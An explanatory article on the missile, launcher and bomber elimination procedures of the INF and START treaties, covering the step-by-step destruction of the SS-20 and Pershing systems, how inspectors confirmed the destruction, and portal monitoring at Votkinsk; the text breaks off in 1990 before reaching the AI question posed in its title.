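# Missile and bomber elimination procedures under the INF and START treaties, and whether removal from AI models could be made as easy to verify

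## What did the INF and START treaties require to be destroyed?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) were arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. They required both countries to scrap missiles, launchers and bombers that could deliver nuclear weapons, but not the nuclear warheads themselves. The treaties specified how to do the scrapping, including where to cut a truck chassis, how deep to dig out a missile silo and how long the remains of a bomber had to lie in the open, so that the other side could check the work with inspectors or satellites.

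### The treaties

The INF Treaty grew out of a dispute over the Soviet SS-20 missile, which could carry three warheads about 5,000 km. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* stresses that the SS-20 was mobile and that its crews could conceal it and redeploy it quickly. In 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe and to seek talks at the same time. The Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983, but after a series of partial offers the two governments agreed to abolish the whole class of missiles. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

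The INF Treaty covered every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, anywhere in the world. Both sides had to destroy missiles with ranges above 1,000 km within three years and those with shorter ranges within 18 months. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) described the treaty to the Senate as the first agreement between the two countries to eliminate an entire class of their missile systems. The ban covered conventionally armed missiles as well as nuclear ones, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) notes, but not cruise missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in August 2019.

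The INF Treaty required the destruction of launchers and other equipment as well as missiles. Its elimination protocol, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), lists five kinds of object for the SS-20: the missile, the launch canister (the sealed tube that stored, carried and fired the missile), the launcher, the transporter vehicle and the fixed structure that housed the launcher. For the older SS-4, the list includes the launch stand, the erector and the propellant tanks. The protocol also covers training missiles and training launchers.

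START I capped longer-range, "strategic" weapons but did not abolish them. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, four successor states took on its obligations, and the treaty entered into force only on 5 December 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. It expired in December 2009. The *START I Treaty* allowed each side up to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 6,000 warheads attributed to them. Each side had seven years to reach those limits, with interim ceilings of 2,100 and then 1,900 missiles and bombers.

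A country therefore had to destroy whatever it held above the ceiling, and within some sublimits it could choose which weapons to give up. The procedures are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996), which is the START I protocol with later amendments. It has sections on silos, submarine launch tubes, mobile launchers and heavy bombers. It includes a procedure for destroying the missile itself only for types of missile for mobile launchers. When a silo was eliminated, its missile also stopped counting as deployed, and the protocol prescribes nothing further for that missile.

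The United States and Russia signed START II in January 1993, but it never entered into force. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, would have reused START I's procedures, with separate rules for the heaviest missiles' silos, which could have been converted to hold lighter missiles. The two countries signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that negotiations on a successor had not begun.

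### Warheads and the vehicles that carry them

The INF and START elimination procedures apply to delivery vehicles and the equipment around them. A delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries a nuclear warhead, the part that explodes, to its target. On a ballistic missile, the warhead sits inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that survives the fall back through the atmosphere. The reentry vehicles sit in the front section, the forward part of the missile.

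START I limited "warheads", but the treaty's definitions annex, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines a warhead as "a unit of account". Nobody counted physical bombs, and each bomber counted as a fixed number of warheads based on its equipment. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight. A bomber equipped only for nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, however many weapons it could carry.

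The same annex defines the weapons. A ballistic missile's rocket motors burn out early, and its payload coasts along an arc for most of its flight, as a thrown stone does. A land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km is an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. A cruise missile is pilotless and self-propelled, and flies much like a small aircraft, with aerodynamic lift keeping it up for most of the way.

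A launcher holds a missile, readies it and fires it. It may be a silo in the ground, a tube in a submarine, or a truck or railcar that can raise the missile upright. A heavy bomber is a bomber that can fly more than 8,000 km without refuelling, or one of any range that is equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 km. The treaty classed American B-52s, B-1s and B-2s as heavy bombers.

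### Why earlier treaties needed less detail

Arms control agreements before 1987 had much less detailed rules. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of the 1970s capped launchers, which each side monitored from outside the other's territory. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says the agreements limited launchers because satellites could in theory detect them, whereas nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. A silo is large, takes months to build and does not move.

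Diplomats call this kind of remote monitoring "national technical means", a term that covers photographic satellites, radars and electronic surveillance. *Verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the phrase in US-Soviet agreements to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says both countries would run these monitoring systems with or without a treaty. The treaties added a promise not to obstruct them. In the SALT I Interim Agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*, each party undertakes not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against them.

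Counting launchers also closed off an easy way to cheat. When the Reagan administration was preparing its first START proposal, the Congressional Research Service (1982) warned about cutting missiles while leaving their launchers in place. Without inspection or some new means of verification, a country could secretly load more missiles into the existing silos and submarine tubes.

The 1970s agreements had their own destruction procedures. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes two protocols, signed in Moscow in July 1974, on dismantling or destroying surplus weapons, one for offensive arms and one for missile defences. American intelligence had to judge the results without inspectors on Soviet soil. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* looked at 67 older ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union should have finished dismantling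 or destroying by early October 1976. At least 39 fully met the agreed procedures. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but some equipment and dismantled parts were still at the sites. So remote monitoring could follow the demolition of a fixed launcher in fair detail, including whether parts remained on site.

One reason that abolishing a class of missile is harder to check than capping launchers is that even a small violation can matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States considered a treaty verifiable if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. A few extra launchers hardly matter by that test when a treaty allows many hundreds. But when a treaty bans a class of missile entirely, every surviving missile is a violation, and a small hidden force would face no opposing force of the same kind.

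The other reason is that a ban on possession also covers missiles that are not on launchers, such as spares in a depot or stages in a factory, which satellites cannot easily count. The INF negotiators therefore added data exchanges and on-site inspections, and they had to specify for each type of missile what an inspector should see before agreeing that it had been eliminated.

START I set a ceiling on weapons but still needed extensive rules, presumably in part because it also counted mobile missiles. New START's negotiating teams included former START inspectors, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes its monitoring regime as less costly and complex than START I's.

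### The vocabulary of the procedures

An accountable item is any object that a treaty counts and limits. Under START I, counting starts at an event that is hard to dispute. A bomber counts from when its airframe first leaves the assembly building, and a submarine's launch tubes count from when the submarine is launched. A silo counts once builders finish digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after they start digging, whichever comes first. Counting ends at an equally definite point. An empty silo still counts as if it held a missile until its owner removes the door and destroys the shaft to a fixed depth.

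Eliminating an item means carrying out the steps the treaty prescribes, after which the item no longer counts under the treaty and its owner cannot readily restore it. The steps are mostly crude, such as burning, crushing, cutting and blowing up. They happen at a declared elimination facility, or in place for things that cannot be moved, such as silos.

Conversion is milder than destruction. It alters a weapon so that it can no longer do the restricted task, but the platform stays in use. For example, a bomber whose weapons bays no longer accept nuclear arms may keep flying with conventional ones. START I has conversion procedures for bombers, while the INF protocol has no conversion procedures.

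Many of the required cuts must avoid assembly joints, the places where the manufacturer made two parts to fit together. If a launcher were taken apart at those joints, a workshop could put it back together. The INF protocol requires cuts "at locations that are not assembly joints", and START I requires the owner to sever a bomber's tail at a place "obviously not an assembly joint".

A visibility period is how long wreckage must lie in the open so that satellites can photograph it. START I required the remains of a bomber's airframe to stay visible for 90 days, unless inspectors came to confirm the destruction sooner. The INF Treaty required the destroyed foundation of a missile shelter to stay visible for six months or until an inspection. When the period ends, the owner may clear the remains away.

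Static display means keeping a disabled weapon whole as an exhibit, for instance in a museum. The INF protocol treated this as a form of elimination. It allowed each side to display up to 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers, after draining or removing the propellant and making the erecting mechanism inoperative. The other side then had 60 days from notification to inspect. START I was stricter, because a displayed weapon changed status but stayed under a separate limit, and a country that took one off display had to destroy it by the ordinary procedure.

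### The two aims of elimination

The INF protocol's procedures are meant to ensure "the reliable determination of the type and number" of the items being eliminated and "to preclude the possibility of restoration" of those items for purposes the treaty forbids (Section II, paragraph 1).

These aims conflict, because an inspector can identify a missile only while it still looks like one, but the surest way to prevent its restoration is to leave nothing recognisable. The protocol therefore requires identification first. Immediately before destruction begins, an inspector from the other side confirms and records the type and number of the items, looking inside the launch canisters if necessary. Inspectors then observe the destruction, and at the end the inspection team leader and a representative of the owner confirm in writing what was eliminated.

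Both aims are also limited in scope. The count covers only the items that the owner brings to the elimination facility, so even an accurate count provides no evidence about missiles that the owner never declared. The bar on restoration applies only to the destroyed item. Building a new missile of the same type would instead breach the treaty's ban on production. The bar also does not cover parts removed beforehand, and paragraph 3 of the same section allows the owner to remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements before the missile reaches the facility.

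## How were the INF missiles and launchers destroyed?

The two countries burned or blew up their solid-fuel missiles, cut up their liquid-fuel and cruise missiles, and stripped and cut their launchers. The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 missiles by launching them. The INF protocol has a separate procedure for each type of missile and for each piece of equipment that went with it. Earlier arms control agreements set a single procedure for a whole class of weapons, according to the State Department analysis that the White House sent to the Senate with the treaty.

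The procedures mostly specified the result and left the method to the owner. For example, a launch canister might have to be cut into two pieces of roughly equal size, but the owner could choose the cutting tool. The two governments could also agree on a different procedure if it achieved the same result.

### Missiles

Most of the missiles ran on solid fuel, which can explode if crushed or cut. The Economist's *How to destroy missiles*, published a few weeks after the signing, says the only way to deactivate the fuel is to use it. By its count, solid fuel powered 1,576 of the 1,752 Soviet missiles then due for destruction and 400 of the 859 American ones.

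For these missiles, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* therefore required the owner first to burn or blow up each stage (one of the motor sections that fire in sequence during flight). The owner then had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up whatever remained, which could include some fuel, nozzles and motor casings. The Soviet Union could explode an SS-20 inside its launch canister to destroy both at once.

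Two old Soviet missile types, the SS-4 and SS-5, ran on liquid fuel. Crews can drain a liquid-fuel missile and then cut it safely, so the protocol did not call for burning or explosives. The Soviets had to cut off the engine nozzles at points away from the assembly joints, then cut every propellant tank and the instrument compartment in two.

The owner had to cut a cruise missile's body lengthwise into two pieces and cut off the wings and tail at points other than the assembly joints. The protocol does not explain the lengthwise cut, but such a cut damages every section of the body, while a cut across the middle would damage only one. The rule covered the American BGM-109G and the Soviet SSC-X-4, which the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed.

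### Canisters, front sections and shelters

The owner could crush a launch canister, flatten it, cut it in two or blow it up. On most types the owner also had to crush or flatten the front section, minus the warhead and guidance equipment. The SS-20's front section included its three reentry vehicles. The Soviet Union could also blow up the front section of an SS-12 or SS-23 together with the missile.

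Each country destroyed its shelters and other fixed structures where they stood. Crews had to take down each structure, remove it from its foundation, and dig up or blow up the foundation. Only bases for intermediate-range missiles had such structures. The Soviet Union only had to remove the SS-4's fuel tanks on the ground from the launch sites.

Training equipment had simpler rules. The owner could crush, flatten, cut in half or blow up a training missile, and had to cut a training launcher's chassis at the same place as a real launcher's. A missile or launcher lost in an accident also counted as eliminated. The country that lost it had to report the loss within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site.

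### The SS-20 launcher, step by step

The SS-20's launcher was a heavy truck, and the protocol required the Soviet Union to do six things to each one:

1. Remove the erector-launcher mechanism, the machinery that raises and launches the missile, from the truck's chassis.
2. Cut every component of that mechanism into two pieces of roughly equal size, away from the assembly joints.
3. Remove the launch support equipment, including the instrument compartments on the outside of the truck.
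4. Cut off the mountings that held the mechanism, and the levelling supports, which keep the truck level.
5. Cut each levelling support into two roughly equal pieces, again away from the assembly joints.
6. Cut off a piece of the chassis at least 0.78 metres long behind the rear axle.

The first three steps remove the launching equipment. The fourth is just as important, because a truck that kept its mountings and supports could be fitted with a new erector. After the fifth step, only a bare truck remains.

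The sixth step, the cut at the back of the truck, presumably removed the part of the frame on which the erector turned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*, a page from the official history of the American inspection agency, has a photograph of Soviet soldiers making this cut at Sarny, in Ukraine. The caption calls the piece the trunnion block, and a trunnion is a pivot. An inspector could check the cut with a tape measure.

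The SS-20 also had a separate transporter vehicle, which carried missiles but did not launch them. Its loading machinery, mountings and supports were removed in much the same way as the launcher's, and at least 0.78 metres of chassis was again cut off. The minimum was 0.85 metres for the SS-23's vehicles and 1.10 metres for the SS-12's. For the SSC-X-4 launcher, the rule instead limited the length of chassis left behind the rear axle to 0.70 metres.

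### Why the Soviet vehicles were only shortened

The protocol required the United States to cut the chassis of all its launchers in half, while the Soviet Union only had to shorten the chassis of its launchers. For the Pershing II, the US Army had to remove the erector-launcher mechanism, cut its components in two, remove the launch support equipment, and then cut the chassis into two roughly equal pieces. The same rule applied to the Pershing IA and the BGM-109G.

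The United States had proposed cutting the chassis of its Pershing II and cruise missile launchers in half. For the SS-20, the protocol instead has "other procedures for rendering it inoperable as a launcher". The State Department's analysis notes this difference but gives no reason for it.

The likely reason is that the Soviet Union wanted to keep using the trucks. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Reports on Missile Removal, Destruction* (1988), an American government collection of translated Soviet news, includes reports from March and April 1988 about using the missile vehicles in construction. One, from the state news agency TASS, is headlined "SS-20 Transporters To Be Cranes". These reports came out after the treaty was signed, so they are evidence of Soviet plans for the vehicles but only indirect evidence of what Soviet negotiators had asked for.

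Keeping the trucks usable made the procedure longer. Eliminating a Pershing II launcher took four steps, including cutting the chassis in half, which visibly left it unable to carry a missile. The SS-20 launcher took six, because the truck could still drive afterwards and the protocol had to deal separately with each feature that made it a launcher. This was close to a conversion, although the protocol treats it as elimination.

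### Destroying missiles by launching them

Each country could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them without warheads, but only in the first six months of the treaty. The Soviet Union had wanted 200 launches each, according to The Economist, and the United States offered 100. Launching suited the Soviet Union, which had more solid-fuel missiles to destroy, large empty areas to fire them into and fewer stands for burning motors on the ground.

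Launching a missile to destroy it looks exactly like testing it, and the treaty banned flight tests of these missiles. The protocol's rules for launches were meant to keep the owner from learning anything of military use:

- Missiles had to go up one at a time, at least six hours apart.
- Every stage had to ignite.
- They had to fly from a declared elimination facility to an impact area already in use for that type, and could not serve as targets for missile interceptors.
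- The owner could not transmit or recover any data from the flight, except unencrypted data for range safety.

The ban on collecting data also covered stages burned on the ground. Engineers test a rocket motor by bolting it to a stand and firing it, so an owner who attached instruments could have run a full motor test and counted it as an elimination. The data could have been useful even though the missile was banned, because both countries kept other solid-fuel missiles that the treaty did not cover. The protocol therefore forbade instruments on any stage due for burning. An inspector checked for them beforehand and then watched the stage continuously until it had burned out.

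The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk in Siberia, and the United States launched none of its missiles. Roland Lajoie, the American general who ran the inspection agency, attributed the American decision to cost and complexity. Lajoie also reports in *The INF Treaty* that all 72 missiles launched on time and that the Soviet crews needed none of their standby missiles. So both governments did learn from the launches that the SS-20 was very reliable at liftoff, and no rule about instruments could have prevented them from learning this.

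### Elimination in the United States and West Germany

The United States destroyed its INF missiles and launchers at four sites. The Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Texas destroyed all the Pershing IA missiles and some of the Pershing IIs, and the Pueblo depot in Colorado destroyed the remaining Pershing IIs. Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona destroyed the cruise missiles and their launchers. An Army maintenance centre at Hausen, West Germany, cut up most of the Pershing II launchers. Lajoie says the Army sold the scrap there, so it did not have to use large transport aircraft to fly the launchers home.

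At the two Pershing sites, crews bolted each motor to a stand and ignited it. After the fuel burned away, they crushed the casing and buried the remains on Army land. According to the State Department's analysis, firing and then crushing was the method the United States had used most often to destroy missiles, so the Army already knew how to do it.

The United States carried out its first elimination in Texas on 8 September 1988, when crews fired two Pershing IA stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, several hundred people watched, including 12 Soviet inspectors, Vice President George Bush and almost a hundred journalists.

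Cruise missiles took less effort. The Air Force drained the fuel and sawed the missiles and their canisters in half, working around the clock, usually over a single weekend. Soviet inspectors flew in, watched for 48 hours and left, and the Air Force prepared the next batch. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Robert Parker, later the agency's director, as counting 17 elimination inspections at the base, which is an average of 26 missiles per inspection.

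People in both countries worried about the smoke. Burning solid fuel releases hydrochloric acid, and Lajoie says the United States brought its missiles home to avoid leaving its allies with a possible environmental problem. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had concluded from tests, including the explosion of a Pershing in the Utah desert in November 1987, that pollution would not be serious. Soviet newspapers answered similar fears in spring 1988. In one piece in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service collection, *Izvestiya* assured a reader that the destruction would be "ecologically harmless".

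### Elimination in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy as the United States, and it used eight sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* lists what happened at each. The Soviets destroyed SS-20s by launching them from Chita and Kansk and by blowing them up at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. They blew up the shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s at Saryozek, in Kazakhstan. They destroyed the liquid-fuel missiles at Lesnaya and the SSC-X-4 cruise missiles at Jelgava. They cut up SS-20 vehicles at Sarny and SS-12 and SS-23 vehicles at Stan'kovo.

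Explosions let the Soviet crews destroy several missiles at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Begin Destroying Missiles as Inspectors Watch* describes one at Saryozek on 1 August 1988, when four nine-ton SS-12s were blown up together in a hollow. Soviet officials had said they would use up to two tons of dynamite. Ten American inspectors watched from a hilltop two miles away. Anti-nuclear activists who had come as observers later collected souvenirs from the wreckage in the crater.

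The SS-20 was much bigger, at 16.5 metres long and 37 tonnes at launch, according to CSIS's *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)*. Soviet troops blew up three of them at Kapustin Yar in late August 1988, using 625 kg of dynamite, while the inspectors stood six kilometres away, according to a Reuters report in The Press, *SS-20 missiles blown up* (1988). The missiles' own fuel presumably supplied most of the fireball.

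Lajoie says that after the explosion, inspectors had to go back to the site and make sure that nothing was left, even when the result was obvious from a distance.

Saryozek worked fastest. It destroyed 957 missiles between August 1988 and October 1989, or about two a day.

Moving the missiles to the elimination facilities was a large job. Shorter-range missiles and their launchers had to await elimination at separate facilities. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that they had to be at least 1,000 km apart, presumably so that nobody could quickly reassemble a working system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Routine Closeout Inspections* describes how one SS-12 base near the Pacific coast was cleared. On 1 July 1988, one train left for Stan'kovo in Belorussia, 7,200 km away, with 14 launchers and four transporter vehicles, and another left for Saryozek, 4,200 km away, with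 20 missiles.

### When did the Soviet eliminations begin?

Sources give different dates for the first Soviet elimination. The chapter on eliminations in the official history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), dates it to 22 July 1988, when an SS-20 was destroyed at Kapustin Yar. But the Los Angeles Times reporter who watched the four SS-12s explode at Saryozek on 1 August called them the first eliminated under the treaty. A fact sheet on the inspection agency's work, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, also starts the Soviet eliminations at Saryozek in August.

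In a third version, Lajoie says he led the team that saw the first Soviet missile destroyed, at Kapustin Yar in August. He is probably describing the explosion of three SS-20s at the end of the month, since Reuters quotes him there. If so, this was the first time the Soviet Union blew up SS-20s under the treaty, not the first elimination of any missile.

The 1 August date at Saryozek is the best supported, by an eyewitness report from that day and by the fact sheet. Only the official history supports the July date. That date also fits poorly with the Reuters report that the Soviet Union began the "wholesale scrapping" of its SS-20s only in late August, although it could have destroyed a single missile earlier.

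The Soviet Union had blown up other INF missiles before these. Reports from April 1988 in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service collection cover the destruction of the first ten shorter-range missiles, in what one headline calls a "trial detonation" at Saryozek. The treaty was not yet in force, so these explosions were not eliminations under its terms.

### Schedule and totals

Each government set its own timetable within the treaty's deadlines and announced each round of eliminations 30 days ahead. Inspectors had to be present for all eliminations except those of training equipment and fixed structures, which they could check afterwards.

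The Soviet Union had far more to destroy, so equal monthly cuts would have left it with the larger force until the end. Richter describes the solution as reciprocity of results, meaning that both sides had to reach the same levels but could make different cuts. The main limit applied after 29 months, when each side's deployed launchers could hold missiles with no more than 171 warheads in total. An SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 57 SS-20s on deployed launchers.

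The table shows the totals and the date the last missile of each type was destroyed, according to the chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Missile | Type | Number destroyed | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | **846** | |
| Pershing II | Intermediate-range, solid fuel | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| BGM-109G | Intermediate-range, cruise | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
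| Pershing IA | Shorter-range, solid fuel | 169 | 6 July 1989 |
| **Soviet Union** | | **1,846** | |
| SS-20 | Intermediate-range, solid fuel | 654 | 12 May 1991 |
| SS-4 | Intermediate-range, liquid fuel | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | Intermediate-range, liquid fuel | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 | Intermediate-range, cruise | 80 | By mid-1989 |
| SS-12 | Shorter-range, solid fuel | 718 | 25 July 1989 |
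| SS-23 | Shorter-range, solid fuel | 239 | 27 October 1989 |

Some reports from 1988 give a combined total of 2,611 missiles instead of 2,692. They used data from November 1987, which the two governments later updated, and they left out the SSC-X-4.

Lajoie estimated that the Soviet Union had to destroy some 6,000 accountable items in front of inspectors, counting missiles, canisters, launchers and other equipment.

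Both countries met the deadlines. The 18 months allowed for eliminating shorter-range missiles ran out at the end of November 1989. The United States finished almost five months early and the Soviet Union about one month early.

The three-year period for eliminating intermediate-range missiles ended on 1 June 1991, but the missiles themselves had to be eliminated 15 days earlier. West Germany had its own Pershing IA missiles with American warheads, and had promised to dismantle them once the two superpowers had destroyed theirs. The last 15 days were meant to give the United States time to bring home the reentry vehicles from the West German missiles and destroy them.

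Crews blew up the last two SS-20s at Kapustin Yar on 12 May, less than a week before their deadline. Crews at Sarny destroyed the last SS-20 launchers and transporter vehicles on 28 May, four days before the final deadline.

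## How did inspectors know that the right missiles were destroyed and none were hidden?

Inspectors could be almost certain about the missiles destroyed in front of them. They could confirm what each one was by measuring, weighing and looking at it, and then watch the crew destroy it. It was much harder to know whether the owner had declared every missile, and inspectors could not prove it. To look for hidden missiles, the two governments checked declarations through repeated visits to bases, monitored one factory in each country, and relied heavily on satellites.

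### The standard measurements

Inspectors needed to know a missile's exact dimensions to confirm that it was, for example, an SS-20. Each government had listed the dimensions of its own missiles in the Memorandum of Understanding, the treaty's shared database. To avoid relying on those figures alone, each side sent a team to measure the other's missiles in the summer of 1988. According to a chapter of the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the American team went to six Soviet elimination facilities. For each type of missile, it measured and weighed one missile, one launcher and one piece of associated equipment, all chosen at random. Later American teams used these measurements as their standard.

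The SS-20 was the difficult case. Lajoie recalls that Soviet officials at first refused to take the missile out of its launch canister, saying it became unstable outside the canister. They eventually agreed and separated the missile into its two stages. The Americans measured and weighed each stage with their own instruments.

The two governments also agreed on the smallest items that inspectors could search for. When visiting a base, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold one of these items. They could examine anything smaller only from the outside, so the hosts did not have to open everything on the base.

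### One elimination inspection from start to finish

After the missiles' owner announced a round of eliminations, the other side gave at least 72 hours' notice of its inspectors' arrival. The treaty's inspection protocol allowed up to 20 inspectors at an elimination, twice as many as on a visit to a base. When the team landed, escorts checked that its equipment had no use beyond the inspection. Only escorts could take photographs. They took any the inspectors asked for, using the inspectors' own instant camera, which made two prints so that each side could keep one.

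At the elimination facility, the inspectors checked the items against the owner's notification and then examined them. When Lajoie led a team to Kapustin Yar in August 1988, the canister was open at both ends so that the inspectors could take measurements and confirm that it held an SS-20. Soviet inspectors made similar checks in Texas, where they weighed Pershing IIs before the Army burned them.

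One person from each side signed the measurements as the team took them. After certifying that it was the right missile, the inspectors withdrew to a safe distance, watched the explosion and went back to check the wreckage.

If the crew departed from the agreed procedure, the inspectors could remind the escorts of "the need for strict compliance", but the inspectors had no power under the protocol to stop the work. They could also record what they had seen in the inspection report, which had to be factual. The team leader and an escort signed the report, and each side kept a copy. Richter notes that neither signer could judge whether the other country was complying with the treaty, because the governments kept that decision for themselves.

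A round of eliminations took about ten days on average. The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations between 1988 and 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### What happened when something did not match?

Under the protocol, inspectors who found something ambiguous asked the escorts about it, and the escorts had to try to answer during the inspection. If the answer did not settle a question about an object or building, the escorts had to photograph that object or building. Any question still unresolved went into the report, with the explanations and photographs.

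Soviet inspectors twice found equipment that looked wrong at Davis-Monthan, the elimination facility for American cruise missiles. Stephen Boyd, the American officer who escorted them, describes both cases in an interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *Eliminating the INF Missiles*. In the first, one of several training missiles contained a fuel bladder, while the others looked like standard trainers. Boyd and the Air Force staff explained that crews used the trainers to practise different tasks, including fuelling. The discussion took about an hour.

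In the second case, some launch canisters were 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. Boyd does not explain the difference, but he inferred that the inspectors were worried the United States might have more models of the missile than it had declared. An undeclared model could mean an undeclared stock of missiles.

The Soviet inspectors asked questions but made no accusations. Their report noted that some trainers did not match the configuration in the Memorandum of Understanding, but it did not class the differences as ambiguities under the treaty. This is the American escort's account, and the inspectors may have been less satisfied than he thought. The note put the discrepancy on record, so the Soviet government could raise it again.

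### How the declarations and visits supported each other

Inspectors checked the declared numbers in baseline inspections before most of the destruction began. American teams carried out 114 of these inspections and Soviet teams 31 between 1 July and 29 August 1988. Together they recorded 7,681 accountable items, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The first American team went to Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in Byelorussia. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, Washington gave Moscow 16 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not say which base it would visit. The team leader waited the required four hours after landing and then named Rechitsa. The Soviets had nine hours to get the team there, and within the first hour they had to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the base.

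At the base, the Soviet commander gave the inspectors a diagram showing where every accountable item was. They searched the site and compared what they found with the diagram. They had 24 hours under the rules but finished in about eight, the Federation of American Scientists reports. On such visits inspectors could also stand at the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

After the baseline inspections, each government could track the other's missiles. The owner had to report every transfer and elimination within 48 hours of finishing it, and update the whole database every six months. The other government could then calculate how many missiles each base should hold at any time and check that number with a short-notice inspection. To hide missiles at a declared base, a country would have had to falsify the figures for the base, the transfers and the elimination facility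 so that they still agreed, without knowing which base the inspectors would choose next.

Close-out inspections confirmed that a base no longer operated as a missile base. The commander at Novosysoyevka, the SS-12 base that sent its launchers and missiles away by train, told *Izvestiya* that "the Americans will not find the missiles here", according to the Federation of American Scientists. An American team spent 24 hours checking the base in October 1988.

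After a base passed its close-out inspection, the owner could use it for something else. Lajoie mentions one in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium. Inspectors could return at short notice, so it was risky to move missiles into a closed base.

Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Both used their full quota of 60 in the first three years. By the time inspections ended in 2001, the United States had carried out 851 inspections of all types and Russia 540, according to the Acronym Institute.

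### Watching the factory at Votkinsk

Counting existing missiles would have achieved little if either country had kept making new ones in breach of the treaty. Inspectors could not enter missile production plants, but each side could keep up to 30 inspectors stationed outside one plant in the other country for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, in Utah.

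The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a mobile ICBM that the INF Treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 only two, but their second stages were also close in size. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the second-stage lengths as 3.07 metres for the SS-25 and 2.87 metres for the SS-20. The Americans worried that the plant might ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

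Anything large enough to be an SS-20 had to leave through a single gate, with one road and one railway line. Sensors covered the two other exits. The plant declared each large shipment in advance, and the inspectors then worked through a series of checks:

1. They measured the vehicle, and could also weigh it. If it was too small or too light to carry an SS-20, it could go.
2. If the vehicle was large enough but the plant said that it held no missile, the inspectors looked inside. The plant had to show that any large container did not hold an SS-20.
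3. If the plant said that the vehicle held a larger missile, such as an SS-25, the inspectors measured the canister.
4. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have the plant open it.

Even with the canister open, an inspector looking in from the end could see the third stage but not much beyond it, Lajoie says, and the second stage most needed measuring. The treaty therefore also allowed the Americans to X-ray the canisters, which would reveal even an SS-20 hidden inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. Lajoie thought the Soviets were unlikely to try this at the one plant with 30 Americans living outside it.

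The Soviet inspectors at Magna had an easier job. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, and the United States had opened it to monitoring mainly to reciprocate. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reports that they used four television cameras, against 28 at Votkinsk. They measured vehicles with a striped pole, while the Americans used an infrared scanner connected to a computer.

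The Soviet Union had declared three missile assembly plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the treaty provided for permanent monitoring at only one, Votkinsk.

### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

CargoScan, the American X-ray machine, arrived late. Soviet officials asked for detailed test results first, because a powerful X-ray might reveal the design of the SS-25's motors and even the composition of its fuel. American officials privately thought this was reasonable. By February 1990 the Americans considered the machine ready, but the Soviets still objected to its safety procedures and to storing its data on magnetic tape.

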